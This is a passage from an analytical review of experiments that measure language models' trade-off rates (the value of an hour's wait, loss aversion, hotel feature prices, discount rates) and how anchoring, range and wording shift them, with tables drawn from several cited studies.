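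Loss aversion in the choices was also weak. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the nine chat models, compared with about 2 in people. λ also varied little across the three forms of presentation, from 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi and from 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5-nano. One likely reason for this stability is that a choice always includes something to compare, even when it has a prompt to itself. Presentation therefore affects stated feelings far more than it affects this particular exchange rate between money won and money lost.

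None of this tests the effect of range. The amounts ran from £0.20 to £12 throughout, and only the models' opportunity to compare them changed. Gains and losses also came from the same grid, so decision by sampling would predict roughly equal weights on the two even when the models could see the whole range. Nobody seems to have repeated Walasek and Stewart's experiment on language models with unequal ranges.

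### Joint presentation and choices

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested whether the switch point in risky choices moves when the choices are presented together rather than in separate prompts. Each choice was between a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability and one of eleven sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. The switch point moved by 1.46 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and did not move for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6.

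The shift for Opus 5 is about 15% of the gamble's average payoff, and nearly five times the standard deviation of its switch point between repeated runs. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures are differences between switch points, so higher numbers mean less stability.)

The three zeros may be specific to gambles like this one, which has an average payoff of 10 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the stability of newer models to their habit of calculating that average and choosing accordingly, which they can do without using the other offers as a guide. No such calculation gives the value of an hour's wait, so a model that shows no shift here might still be influenced by the range of offers when it trades time for money.

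### The same routes at five price levels

Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, come closest to varying the range alone, using a real exchange rate. In a single prompt, they asked GPT-4o to play a traveller and rank 13 driving routes that differed in toll, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. The routes ranged from a free one that took 40 minutes to an $18 one that took 10.

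The researchers then multiplied every toll by 1/3, 2/3, 4/3 or 5/3 and left the times unchanged. GPT-4o ranked the routes 60 times for each of 128 traveller profiles. They used the rankings to estimate how much each minute and each dollar reduced a route's appeal. The ratio of the two gives the value of an hour.

The researchers' regression implies the following values for a woman in her twenties who has a bachelor's degree, is travelling on business and earns $25 an hour. The average price of an hour saved is their own summary of how toll differences between the routes compare with time differences.

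| Tolls, relative to the middle set | Average price of an hour saved | Estimated value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $9.70 | $10.90 |
| 2/3 | $19.40 | $20.10 |
| 1 | $29.10 | $27.60 |
| 4/3 | $38.80 | $34.10 |
| 5/3 | $48.50 | $43.00 |

With tolls five times as high, an hour of the same traveller's time appears to be worth 3.9 times as much. In every row, the estimate is within about 12% of the average price on offer. Raising the traveller's wage from $15 to $50 an hour had a much smaller effect, increasing the estimates by 22% to 38%.

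A traveller with a fixed value of time would change her rankings as the tolls changed, and the estimate would stay about the same. If she values an hour at $20, saving 30 minutes is worth $10 to her, so she should prefer a 10-minute toll route to a free 40-minute one when the toll is $5 and reject it when the toll is $25. The estimate would stay near $20 an hour. If GPT-4o had returned identical rankings at every price level, the estimate would have risen exactly fivefold. It rose by a factor of 3.9, much closer to fivefold than to no change, so the model seems to have adjusted its rankings only slightly.

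Yan and colleagues consider this humanlike, because estimates of people's value of time also rise when surveys offer more expensive time savings. It may also be a reasonable inference, if high tolls are a sign that saving time is worth more on that road. Alternatively, the prompt's sample answer, which ranked all 13 routes, may have influenced GPT-4o's rankings.

The result also doesn't prove that GPT-4o judged each toll against the others. Some models respond to percentage rather than dollar differences in price. In *PriceBench* (2026), a logarithmic price response fitted 10 of 21 models best, and a linear one fitted another 10 best. Multiplying all the tolls by five doesn't change the percentage differences between the paid routes' tolls, so a model with a logarithmic response would barely change its rankings even if it considered each route in isolation. The researchers' formula assumes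 a linear response, so it would calculate a rising value of time from those stable rankings.

The two explanations make different predictions about a single pair of routes. Suppose GPT-4o has to choose between the free 40-minute route and a 10-minute route for $9, once with cheap routes elsewhere on the list and once with expensive ones. If it judges tolls against the rest of the list, the $9 route should look better among the expensive ones. If it responds only to percentages, the other routes should make no difference.

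## Does the first value shown pull the answer towards it?

A number shown before a question often pulls a language model's estimate towards it, even when the number comes from a roulette wheel. The effect varies widely between models and prompts, and sometimes the estimate moves away from the number. Trade-off rates may well shift in the same way, since the prices people state in surveys depend on the first amount mentioned. But the evidence on models comes mainly from factual estimates and haggling, and no published study seems to have varied the first offer and then measured a model's switch point.

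### From a wheel to an index

Tversky and Kahneman described the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring, and suggested that people start from the number they have and adjust it too little.

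Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) proposed an index for comparing such effects:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. A negative index means the answers moved away from the anchors. For the wheel, the index is 20/55, or 0.36. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for people.

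The index can make a large change in a rate look small because it divides the change by the distance between the anchors, which may be much larger than either price. Suppose one group sees €10 before pricing an hour's wait and another sees €100, and their median prices are €30 and €48. The index is 18/90 = 0.2, but the shift factor is 48/30 = 1.6. If the high anchor were €1,000 and the prices stayed the same, the index would drop to 0.018 while the shift factor remained 1.6.

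### First bids in surveys of people

Economists met this problem long before language models existed, in surveys about things with no market price, such as cleaner air. Many of these surveys ask whether the respondent would pay a proposed amount, called a bid. *Estimating the economic value of ultrafine particles information* (2021) describes a common version with a second question, which doubles the bid after a Yes and halves it after a No. This is a two-step search for the respondent's switch point.

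Such surveys can suffer from starting-point bias, which *Revisiting money and labor for valuing environmental goods and services* (2020) defines as an estimate that ends up close to the starting value. Herriges and Shogren (1996) modelled it by assuming that the first bid changes the respondent's own valuation:

revised value = (1 − γ) × original value + γ × first bid.

If the anchoring index γ (gamma) is 0.2 and the original value is €35, a first bid of €10 gives a revised value of €30 and a first bid of €100 gives €48. These are the two medians in the example above.

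The bias can also make the survey record the wrong interval. With a first bid of €80, the same respondent says No, and the second bid is €40. The first bid has raised the respondent's value from €35 to €44, so they say Yes. The survey then records a value between €40 and €80, which excludes their original value.

Respondents whose answers are pulled towards the first value aren't necessarily irrational. *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues, 2020) notes that people unsure what a product is worth may take the proposed price as a rough guide, or as a sign of quality. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016), a survey about the Large Hadron Collider, raises the same possibility. It adds that respondents may wrongly think the second question is about a different programme from the first.

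Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) ruled out this defence by using a number that couldn't signal quality. For each of several products, students said whether they would pay a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16, a shift factor of 3.5. Yet almost all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

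Another of their experiments comes closer to a waiting-time rate, because students said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise for different lengths of time. They first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 or 50 cents. Students shown 10 cents then asked for about 40 cents on average, and those shown 50 cents asked for about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that an arbitrary number sets the level of people's prices, but the prices keep a sensible order.

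If language models behave this way, orderly prices are weak evidence that their level is right. An anchor that doubled a model's price in euros for every inconvenience would not change their ranking. The rate between two inconveniences, such as how many kilometres of walking equal an hour's wait, would also stay the same because the doubling cancels out.

### Random numbers and factual estimates

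In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) gave a version of the wheel experiment to six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Each prompt gave the anchor twice, first as the result of a spin and then in a question about whether the true percentage was higher or lower. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that the model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, and used the probability-weighted average as the model's estimate. On five questions about UN membership, the median shift across the models was 7.17 percentage points when the anchor changed from 10 to 65, compared with 20 in the original experiment. The corresponding indices are 0.13 and 0.36.

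This doesn't establish that models are less prone to anchoring than people. A model that is uncertain of the answer spreads its probability widely, which keeps the average near 50% and hides part of any pull. On the other hand, some of the shift may be copying, since a model is likely to repeat a number that appears twice in a text. The human and model figures also come from different questions, one for people and five for the models. The shifts remained mostly positive when Valencia-Clavijo used other pairs of anchors 55 points apart, although Llama-2-7B's were sometimes negative.

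The paper also measures how much the anchor contributes to the probability of each answer by removing parts of the prompt in every possible combination. In GPT-Neo-125M, this contribution was often lower with the high anchor, even though the estimate was higher. This can happen because the contribution is averaged over all 101 answers. If an anchor raised the log-probability of every answer by the same amount, the average contribution would rise but the estimate would not change.

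Vaccaro shows how much the result can depend on the design. Vaccaro combined nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. Across these versions, the anchoring index ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could select versions that show humanlike anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. To prevent this, Vaccaro proposes that researchers preregister their studies by publicly committing to a design and analysis before collecting any data.

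With 2,430 estimates, some would be extreme by chance alone, and the range doesn't show where most of them lie. Vaccaro makes no claim about whether models anchor. The demonstration is best read as a reason to distrust any single published index, including the 0.13 above.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, and before each one they put an irrelevant sentence that gave a number from a slot machine. In the control prompts, they replaced that number with a string of Xs so they could measure the effects of low and high anchors separately. The table gives the change in each model's average answer as a share of the range of options.

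| Model | Low anchor | High anchor | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | 0.09 |

The options run from the low anchor to the high one, so the last column is roughly an anchoring index based on averages. Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, falls within Vaccaro's human range.

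### How the number reaches the answer

Owusu and colleagues also scored each prompt in these four models by the log-odds of the correct option against the option that matched the anchor. On average, the slot-machine number lowered this score in every model, meaning that the matching option became more likely relative to the correct one. The researchers then ranked the connections between each model's internal components by how much each connection seemed to contribute to the drop.

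To test the ranking, the researchers ran the control prompt, left the top-ranked connections alone and overwrote the rest with values from the anchored prompt. If the top-ranked connections carry the effect, the score should stay close to its control level even with the anchor being processed elsewhere in the model. The score stayed close to that level much more reliably when the researchers ranked connections than when they ranked whole components. This suggests that anchoring depends on how information flows between components rather than on a few "biased" parts.

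Low and high anchors mostly act through the same connections. About two-thirds of the connections in the top 5% for one direction were also in the top 5% for the other, and connections chosen using low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. The same connections may therefore carry a number, high or low, from the prompt to the matching answer. But we would also expect this result from copying, since the anchor is always one of the nine options.

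A model's confidence also seems to affect its susceptibility to anchors. Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, in which confident models could resist anchors even when wrong, while unsure models remained susceptible even when accurate. A model can be more or less decided about the price of an hour's wait, even though there is no correct answer, and the slope k of its acceptance curve is one measure of this. If an anchor changes the log-odds of accepting every offer by 0.5, the switch point moves by a factor of 1.28 when k = 2 but only 1.06 when k = 8.

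All of these estimates come from questions with many possible answers, whereas most rate experiments allow only two. Owusu and colleagues tested fewer options and found the effect became unstable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the expected shift in both directions on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. With two options, a high anchor also lowered its average answer by 42% of the range. Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed, showing the expected shifts on 85% of questions with nine options and 87% with two.

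Perhaps the instruction-trained Qwen model avoids a slot-machine number that reappears among so few answers because the repetition resembles a trick question. A Yes or No to an offer wouldn't trigger this, because neither word repeats the anchor. It would be risky to assume that an index from a nine-option question applies to a two-option choice.

### When the first number is an offer

The result of a spin carries no information about the United Nations, so a sensible agent should ignore it. A seller's asking price is different because sellers usually know something about what they are selling. Suppose a buyer thinks a used bicycle is worth about €200, with a standard deviation of €20, and knows that asking prices scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of €40. If both errors follow bell curves, the buyer should give the asking price a weight of

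20² / (20² + 40²) = 0.2.

A perfectly rational buyer would then have an anchoring index of 0.2, but the same index would indicate bias if the number came from spinning a wheel. Negotiation experiments are therefore not straightforward evidence of irrationality, although researchers often present them that way.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from an online marketplace, with a target price for each buyer and seller. In one condition the researchers gave no instructions about tactics, in another they told the seller to open above its target, and in a third they also warned the buyer about this. They ran 322 negotiations per condition. They reported results in units of utility, which can be converted into the final price's position on a scale from the buyer's target (0%) to the seller's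 (100%).

| Model on both sides | No instruction | High opening offer | High opening offer, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

When the seller opened high, the final price rose for every model, and the warning undid between 16% and 49% of the increase. GPT-4o and Llama 3 reported slightly more satisfaction as buyers when the seller had opened high, perhaps because they had talked the seller down from a higher price. Asking a model whether it got a good deal would therefore be a poor way to detect the effect.

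One negotiation over an apartment shows that the anchoring index can also exaggerate a change. Without instructions, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. With instructions to open high, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The final price rose by $300 after a $200 increase in the opening offer, which gives an index of 1.5, but the shift factor is only 1.14.

That index also suggests that more than the opening offer had changed. A seller told to start high may also bargain harder in later turns, and the final price depends on both sides. To isolate the buyer's response, the researchers would have to write the seller's opening offer themselves and hold the rest of the seller's behaviour constant.

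Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but the support is mixed. With o1 as the buyer, the high opening raised the final price by about 28 points on the scale in the table, about the same as with GPT-4o. The warning about this tactic halved the increase for o1 but reduced it by only about a sixth for GPT-4o. With QwQ, the price rose by 18 points without the warning and not at all with it, compared with 29 and 14 for Qwen2.5, the model QwQ is based on. So reasoning reduced anchoring in both models when they were warned, but only in QwQ when they were not.

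Two other studies report correlations between the first offer and the final price. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found a correlation of 0.716 when GPT-4 played both buyer and seller. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the game with newer models and found 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ríos and colleagues take this as evidence that better reasoning hasn't removed anchoring.

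That conclusion is too strong. The models chose their own opening offers, and a seller with high costs has reason both to open high and to hold out for more. Ríos and colleagues tried to allow for this by expressing each price as a position between the seller's cost, drawn at random from 20 to 40, and the buyer's limit, drawn from 60 to 80. But this conversion can create a correlation by itself. If every seller opened at 60 and every game ended at 50, the opening offer would have no effect on the final price, yet the two converted prices would still rise and fall together as the costs and limits varied, with a correlation of nearly 0.9. The actual games were not far from this example, since the researchers also found that opening offers bunched at round sums such as 50.

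A simple bargaining habit could also produce a genuine effect without changing either model's valuation of the item. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to split the difference between the last two offers. If both sides keep doing this after a first offer p₁ and a counteroffer p₂, the price approaches (p₁ + 2p₂)/3. With the counteroffer fixed, raising the first offer by €30 then raises the final price by €10, an index of one-third.

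### Where an anchor can enter a trade-off rate

The clearest opening for an anchor is the first offer in a step-by-step search. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses such a search for 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. It keeps the immediate sum and the delay fixed, and changes the later sum by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that could contain the switch point. After up to 20 steps, the switch point gives a discount rate:

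discount rate = (later sum / immediate sum − 1) / delay.

This formula can magnify an anchor's effect. If a model is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in 50 days, its discount rate is 2% a day. If an anchor raised the switch point by 20%, from $100 to $120, the discount rate would rise by 40%, to 2.8% a day.

Giving every offer its own prompt stops earlier offers from acting as anchors, but the starting point may still affect the result because the answers are noisy. For example, if a model has a switch point of €12 and a slope of 2, and the search starts at €10, the model has a 41% chance of accepting that first offer. If it accepts, the search rules out everything above €10. The model will then refuse most of the lower offers, which pushes the search back up to just below €10. Results therefore tend to collect near the starting value, much as they would with a real anchor. With a slope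 of 8, the chance of accepting €10 falls to 19%.

An experiment on first offers would have to separate this noise from a pull towards the first value. It could run the same search starting from €3 and from €100, first with a fresh prompt for every offer and then in one continuous conversation. With fresh prompts, any effect of the starting value must come from the search procedure, because the model doesn't see earlier offers. A larger effect in the continuous conversation would show that earlier offers influence the answer.

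Even that extra dependence might be reasonable. If a company has just offered €100 for an hour's wait, an assistant might turn down €10 and hold out for a better offer, because the company can evidently afford more. To test for an arbitrary anchor, a researcher could put the number somewhere irrelevant, such as on the user's queue ticket, and offer the same sums afterwards in separate prompts.

Anchors can also come from the instructions. A prompt that asks a model to state a price may include a sample answer such as "€20" to show the format. This number comes before every trial, so repeating the experiment would reproduce the bias, and the error bar could be narrow despite it. Collecting a second set of answers with a different number in the example would reveal the problem.

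Earlier trials left in the conversation are harder to classify. Some contain useful information, such as the user's previous choices in the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues, while others contain only the amounts the researcher happened to try first. As noted above, Kimi K2.5 rated money differently when its earlier ratings were visible.

The layout of earlier trials in the prompt can also affect the answer. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, models favoured options that had paid more than the ones they were originally paired with. This bias was strongest when the prompt explicitly compared past payoffs. In GPT-4-Turbo, it almost disappeared when the researchers listed each payoff on a separate line, which broke up the original groupings. A rate measured late in a long conversation may therefore depend on how the researcher formats the earlier trials, as well as on the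 amounts in them.

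## How large are the shifts compared with the rates themselves?

Rewording a question usually changes a trade-off rate less than switching models does, but the shift is often large enough to make the rate unreliable. In the most complete set of published rates, for an hour's wait, one rewording typically raised or lowered a model's rate by a factor of about 2.3, while two typical models differed by a factor of 5.5. When a change also gives the model new information, such as what a user chose before, the shift can be tenfold.

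### One hour's wait in eleven versions

Cedro and colleagues asked six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, about a 60-minute wait in their original wording and in ten others. In the original wording, the model is an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. In the first-person version, the user writes directly to the model, beginning with "Hi, can you help me make this decision?"

| Model | Third person (original) | First person | Shift factor |
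|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | 0.47 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | 0.61 |

Two rates rose and four fell, so an average across models would hide almost all of the effect. The geometric mean of the factors by which the rates changed is only 1.06, but the median shift, ignoring direction, is a factor of 2.3. The researchers' standard errors are at most about 11% of each rate, so chance could explain Llama's shift but hardly any of the others.

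The models' rates also differ less from each other in the first person than in the third. The highest rate is 55 times the lowest in the third person but only 7 times in the first, and the median ratio between pairs of models falls from 5.5 to 2.5. Under first-person wording, two models therefore differ about as much as one model's rate changes between the two wordings. The models' ranking is partly preserved, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but DeepSeek V3 moves from the third-lowest rate to the second-highest.

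Most of the shift looks like an artifact, because both versions offer the same money for the same hour. The model decides alone in one version and helps somebody decide in the other, and a cautious assistant might require more money when it decides alone. But that can't explain why the rates for Gemini and DeepSeek were lower when they decided alone.

Other versions had larger effects. When the models had to reason before answering, all six prices fell, by amounts ranging from about 4% for Llama to about 93% for Mixtral (from €7.95 to €0.55). Gemini's price fell below €0.10, the lowest offer, so its shift factor must be under 0.5 but can't be determined exactly. Naming the kind of appointment moved Mixtral's price to €2.10 for a lawyer and €31.98 for a general practitioner. This version gives the models new information, and a delay in seeing a doctor may well matter more, but Claude's price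 for waiting was lower for the doctor than for the lawyer.

For most models, mentioning the user's gender changed the price more than which gender was mentioned. GPT-4o's price rose to €6.39 for a woman and €6.15 for a man, while Claude's fell to €8.87 and €8.57. Gemini was an exception, with a price of €0.30 for a woman and €0.76 for a man.

Changing the language had the largest effects. French raised all six prices, by factors from 1.4 for GPT-4o to 11 for Mixtral. In Chinese, Claude's price fell by almost half, but Llama and Mixtral refused every offer up to €1,000. Cedro and colleagues point out that the pattern doesn't follow the cost of living, as it might if the models used the language as a clue to local prices.

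Llama's shift factor in Chinese is therefore above 1,000, although its price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version. Llama also accepted about €1 for waits of up to five hours, so the English price may have been stable because it barely depended on the wait. The prompt writes each amount in euros and cents, and the two offers nearest to €1 were €0.93 and €1.02, so Llama may have refused any offer that began with "0 euros".

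### Differences between goods

In five of the six models, the rate for waiting an hour for food while hungry was 3.3 to 11 times the rate for waiting an hour for an appointment. For GPT-4o the ratio was 4.4, twice the size of its first-person wording shift. We can be fairly confident that hunger itself raises the model's rate.

Claude's prices for a 5 km walk (€8.57) and an hour's wait (€11.09) are much closer. Its first-person price for the wait is lower than its third-person price for the walk, so comparing those two would reverse the order. Cedro and colleagues write that only GPT-4o priced the walk and the wait very differently, which is right in euros. Gemini had the largest gap as a ratio, with a price for the walk 13 times its price for the wait, compared with 4.2 times for GPT-4o.

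The first-person wording might also have lowered Claude's price for the walk. If it multiplied every price by 0.61, the rate between walking and waiting would stay the same, as it would under coherent arbitrariness. Cedro and colleagues reworded only the question about waiting for an appointment, so their data can't show whether the wording changes both prices by the same factor.

### What moves the price of a hotel feature

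The hotel study by Reusens and colleagues shows how several goods shift together, because each experiment prices six features at once. In their simplest check, they swapped the order of the two rooms in every choice. Across the six features, the median shift was a factor of 1.09 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 1.26 for GPT-4o and 1.44 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The largest of these shifts were in features that had little influence on the models. GPT-4o's price for a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 a night, but the weight behind the first figure was not clearly different from zero. Llama's price for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193, although the coefficients printed in the paper imply about HK$363 for the second figure. For access to the hotel club, which influenced all three models most, the swap changed each model's price by at most 20%.

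Three paraphrases of the whole prompt gave a similar ranking of the models. Gemini's prices stayed close together, GPT-4o's spread further, and Llama's spread furthest, with some negative prices. Most prices stayed at a similar level when the rooms were quoted in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars, though GPT-4o's price for club access rose above Llama's. None of these changes gives the model new facts about the rooms.

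Lengthening or shortening a description can change a price by a factor of about two or more. Adding that the harbour view takes in famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets almost doubled the view's price for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama. Cutting the clause about breakfast and cocktails roughly halved the price of club access in all three models. A sensible guest would also respond to such details, but the size of the response gives hotels, which write the descriptions, an easy way to influence a booking assistant.

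The user's previous choices had an even stronger effect. Reusens and colleagues showed each model three earlier decisions in which the user had always taken the more expensive room. The measured price of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. An assistant should learn from such choices, so the direction of this shift is not a fault.

The factors are hard to take literally. Gemini's new price for club access would be about HK$8,500 a night, but no two rooms in the study differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so the figure extrapolates far beyond the choices the model faced. It is so large because the formula divides by the weight on price, which is close to zero when price barely affects a model's choices.

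The same problem is more extreme when the prompt says that the user is on a business trip, the employer pays for everything, and the stay should be as comfortable as possible. Gemini's price for club access then reaches HK$92,562 a night, 109 times the original. That factor shows little more than that price hardly affected Gemini's choices, which is reasonable given the prompt.

The earlier expensive choices changed Llama's rates between features as well as its rates in money. The features' values in money rose by factors ranging from 2.5 for the guest smartphone to 25.7 for the view, whereas a lower weight on price alone would have raised them all by the same factor. Club access had been worth several times as much as the view, and afterwards the two were worth about the same.

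### A few words against $150

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) compares the effect of changing the wording with the effect of changing the price. The 2026 version tests four models with public weights: Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. In the main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two. Mohammadi reads the probability of each answer directly from the model, so the results don't include random variation between runs.

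Mohammadi makes ten small edits that leave the flights unchanged, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or turning the commas after the prices into semicolons. Each edit can be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 wordings. For comparison, Mohammadi also raises Flight A's price by $150, so that it costs as much as Flight B but is still three hours slower.

In Muse Glimmer, that price rise lowers the log-odds of choosing Flight A by 3.25 under the original wording and by 2.50 with all ten edits. Writing "Option" instead of "Flight" raises the log-odds by 0.50, about 15% of the price rise's effect under the original wording. Adding four invisible characters after the question raises the probability of choosing Flight A from 43.8% to 53.1%.

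Mohammadi measures each edit's contribution with the Shapley value, which averages the edit's effect over every order in which the edits could be added. In this example, the ten values add up to 1.16 ignoring their signs, but their net effect is only 0.50 because some edits shift the choice towards Flight A and others towards Flight B. Both figures are well below the effect of the price rise.

In Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than a $150 price change on half of the 16 flight questions. In the Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits on three-quarters of the questions. These totals add up the sizes of the effects regardless of direction, so they can be large even when the edits mostly cancel out.

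Mohammadi then added the word "only" before the $200 price, which should make the cheaper flight more attractive. The table counts the 1,024 wordings by how the probability of choosing that flight changed.

| Model | Lowered | Unchanged | Raised | Mean change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 429 | 248 | 347 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 334 | 557 | 133 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,021 | 0 | 3 | −3.02 |
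| Gemma 4 12B | 994 | 7 | 23 | −3.04 |

Under Muse Glimmer's original wording, "only" raises the probability of the cheaper flight enough to make it the more likely answer. A researcher who tested just that wording would report a framing effect that disappears or reverses in most of the others. Many of Qwen's cases show no change, partly because Mohammadi counts any change of up to about 0.31 as zero.

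The Gemma results, by contrast, are consistent. "Only" makes the cheaper flight less likely in almost every wording, and the same happens when the cheaper flight comes second. But a large change in log-odds does not always mean a different choice. In its original answer, Gemma 4 31B already gives the cheaper flight a probability below one in a thousand, so "only" makes an unlikely answer even less likely.

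### Why the price of an hour moved less than the choices

The same paper estimates a trade-off rate for each wording, in dollars per hour of travel time saved. Mohammadi fits a linear regression to the log-odds for the 16 questions and divides the weight on an hour by the weight on a dollar. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the prompt describes the model as a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices.

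| Model | Original wording | Range over 1,024 wordings | Highest / lowest | Budget-conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $54.59 | $49.78 to $64.54 | 1.3 | $30.84 |
| Muse Glimmer | $60.85 | $46.95 to $85.52 | 1.8 | $46.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $50.94 | $44.09 to $56.51 | 1.3 | $25.33 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $50.83 | $45.24 to $59.78 | 1.3 | $24.83 |

These rates are much steadier than the individual choices. One reason is that the regression separates a preference between the flights from a preference between the letters. In the main example, the fitted log-odds of answering "A" are

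α + 3β(W − 50),

where β is the weight on a dollar, W is the price of an hour, and α is a general tendency to answer "A". An edit that makes the letter A more attractive changes α and can reverse the choice, but it leaves W alone.

The persona "You are a consumer" contains almost no information about the respondent. It lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 91.5% to 56.2% but raised the model's price for an hour by only 3%. The budget-conscious persona, which does contain relevant information, halved that price.

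The other, less encouraging reason for the stability is that the choice of prices and durations can itself produce a rate near $50 an hour. Every flight costs either $200 or $350 and takes either two hours or five. If a model gives the same weight to being $150 cheaper as to being three hours faster, the formula gives $150/3 = $50 an hour, regardless of what an hour is worth to anyone. All four estimates under the original wording are between $50 and $61.

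The hotel and smartphone questions show the same pattern. The hotel ratio is $15 per mile, and the estimates under the original wording run from $12 to $17. The smartphone ratio is $0.78 per gigabyte, and the estimates run from $0.68 to $0.98. Mohammadi notes that the design doesn't force this result, since the models could have weighted the two attributes very differently. But only two of the 16 questions in each set involve a real trade-off, and the models' choices may mostly reflect which option is better on each attribute. If so, doubling the price gap would roughly double the estimated rate, much as higher tolls raised GPT-4o's value of time in the experiment by Yan and colleagues.

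### Results that held steady

The strongest evidence of stability comes from a study of patience. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, then fitted an annual interest rate to each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a factor of 3.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers gave the user one of 36 names and repeated the experiment with six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the interest rate, while the name explained 0.31%, which was not statistically significant. Everything other than the model, including the name, accounts for only about 2% of the variance. If the six models differed as much in this test as in the main experiment, that 2% would correspond to a typical deviation of about 0.35 percentage points,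 on rates of roughly 4% to 11%.

Names barely matter here, but changing a name is a very mild change, since it leaves the amounts, the delay, the question and the model's role the same. We can't infer from these results what would happen if the user wrote in the first person or in French.

A small share of the variance can hide large shifts. In the first table, wording typically changed a model's waiting price by a factor of 2.3. Yet the same calculation, applied to the logarithms of the table's 12 prices, attributes less than 0.1% of the variance to the wording and 80% to the model. The remaining 20% comes from models reacting to the wording in different ways, so the 0.1% alone understates the effect of wording. The *EconEvals* result is convincing because so little variance is left over in total.

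*PriceBench* tested stronger changes, using hotel bookings. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the amount a model would pay for one more point of guest review score ranged from $68 to $1,071, a factor of 16. For six models across that range, the benchmark changed the format in four ways: presenting the hotels as structured data, listing the price first, describing the client briefly, or asking for reasoning before the answer.

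The direction of the preferences stayed the same in almost every case. All the models still favoured better reviews, and the only weight on price with the wrong sign was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The order of the models also changed little in the three formats that required a one-letter answer, with rank correlations of at least 0.89. With reasoning, the correlation fell to 0.60. That version covered only five models, and a correlation that high among five models would arise by chance about one time in six.

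The dollar amounts moved far more. The client description raised the price of a review point in all six models, and in Google's Gemma2 9B it rose from $70 to $215. Reasoning lowered it in all five, and in Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini it fell from $1,020 to $147. Phi-4 Mini gave little weight to price in the original format, so its dollar figure there was probably unstable, like the enormous hotel prices above.

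### Fairness as a trade-off rate

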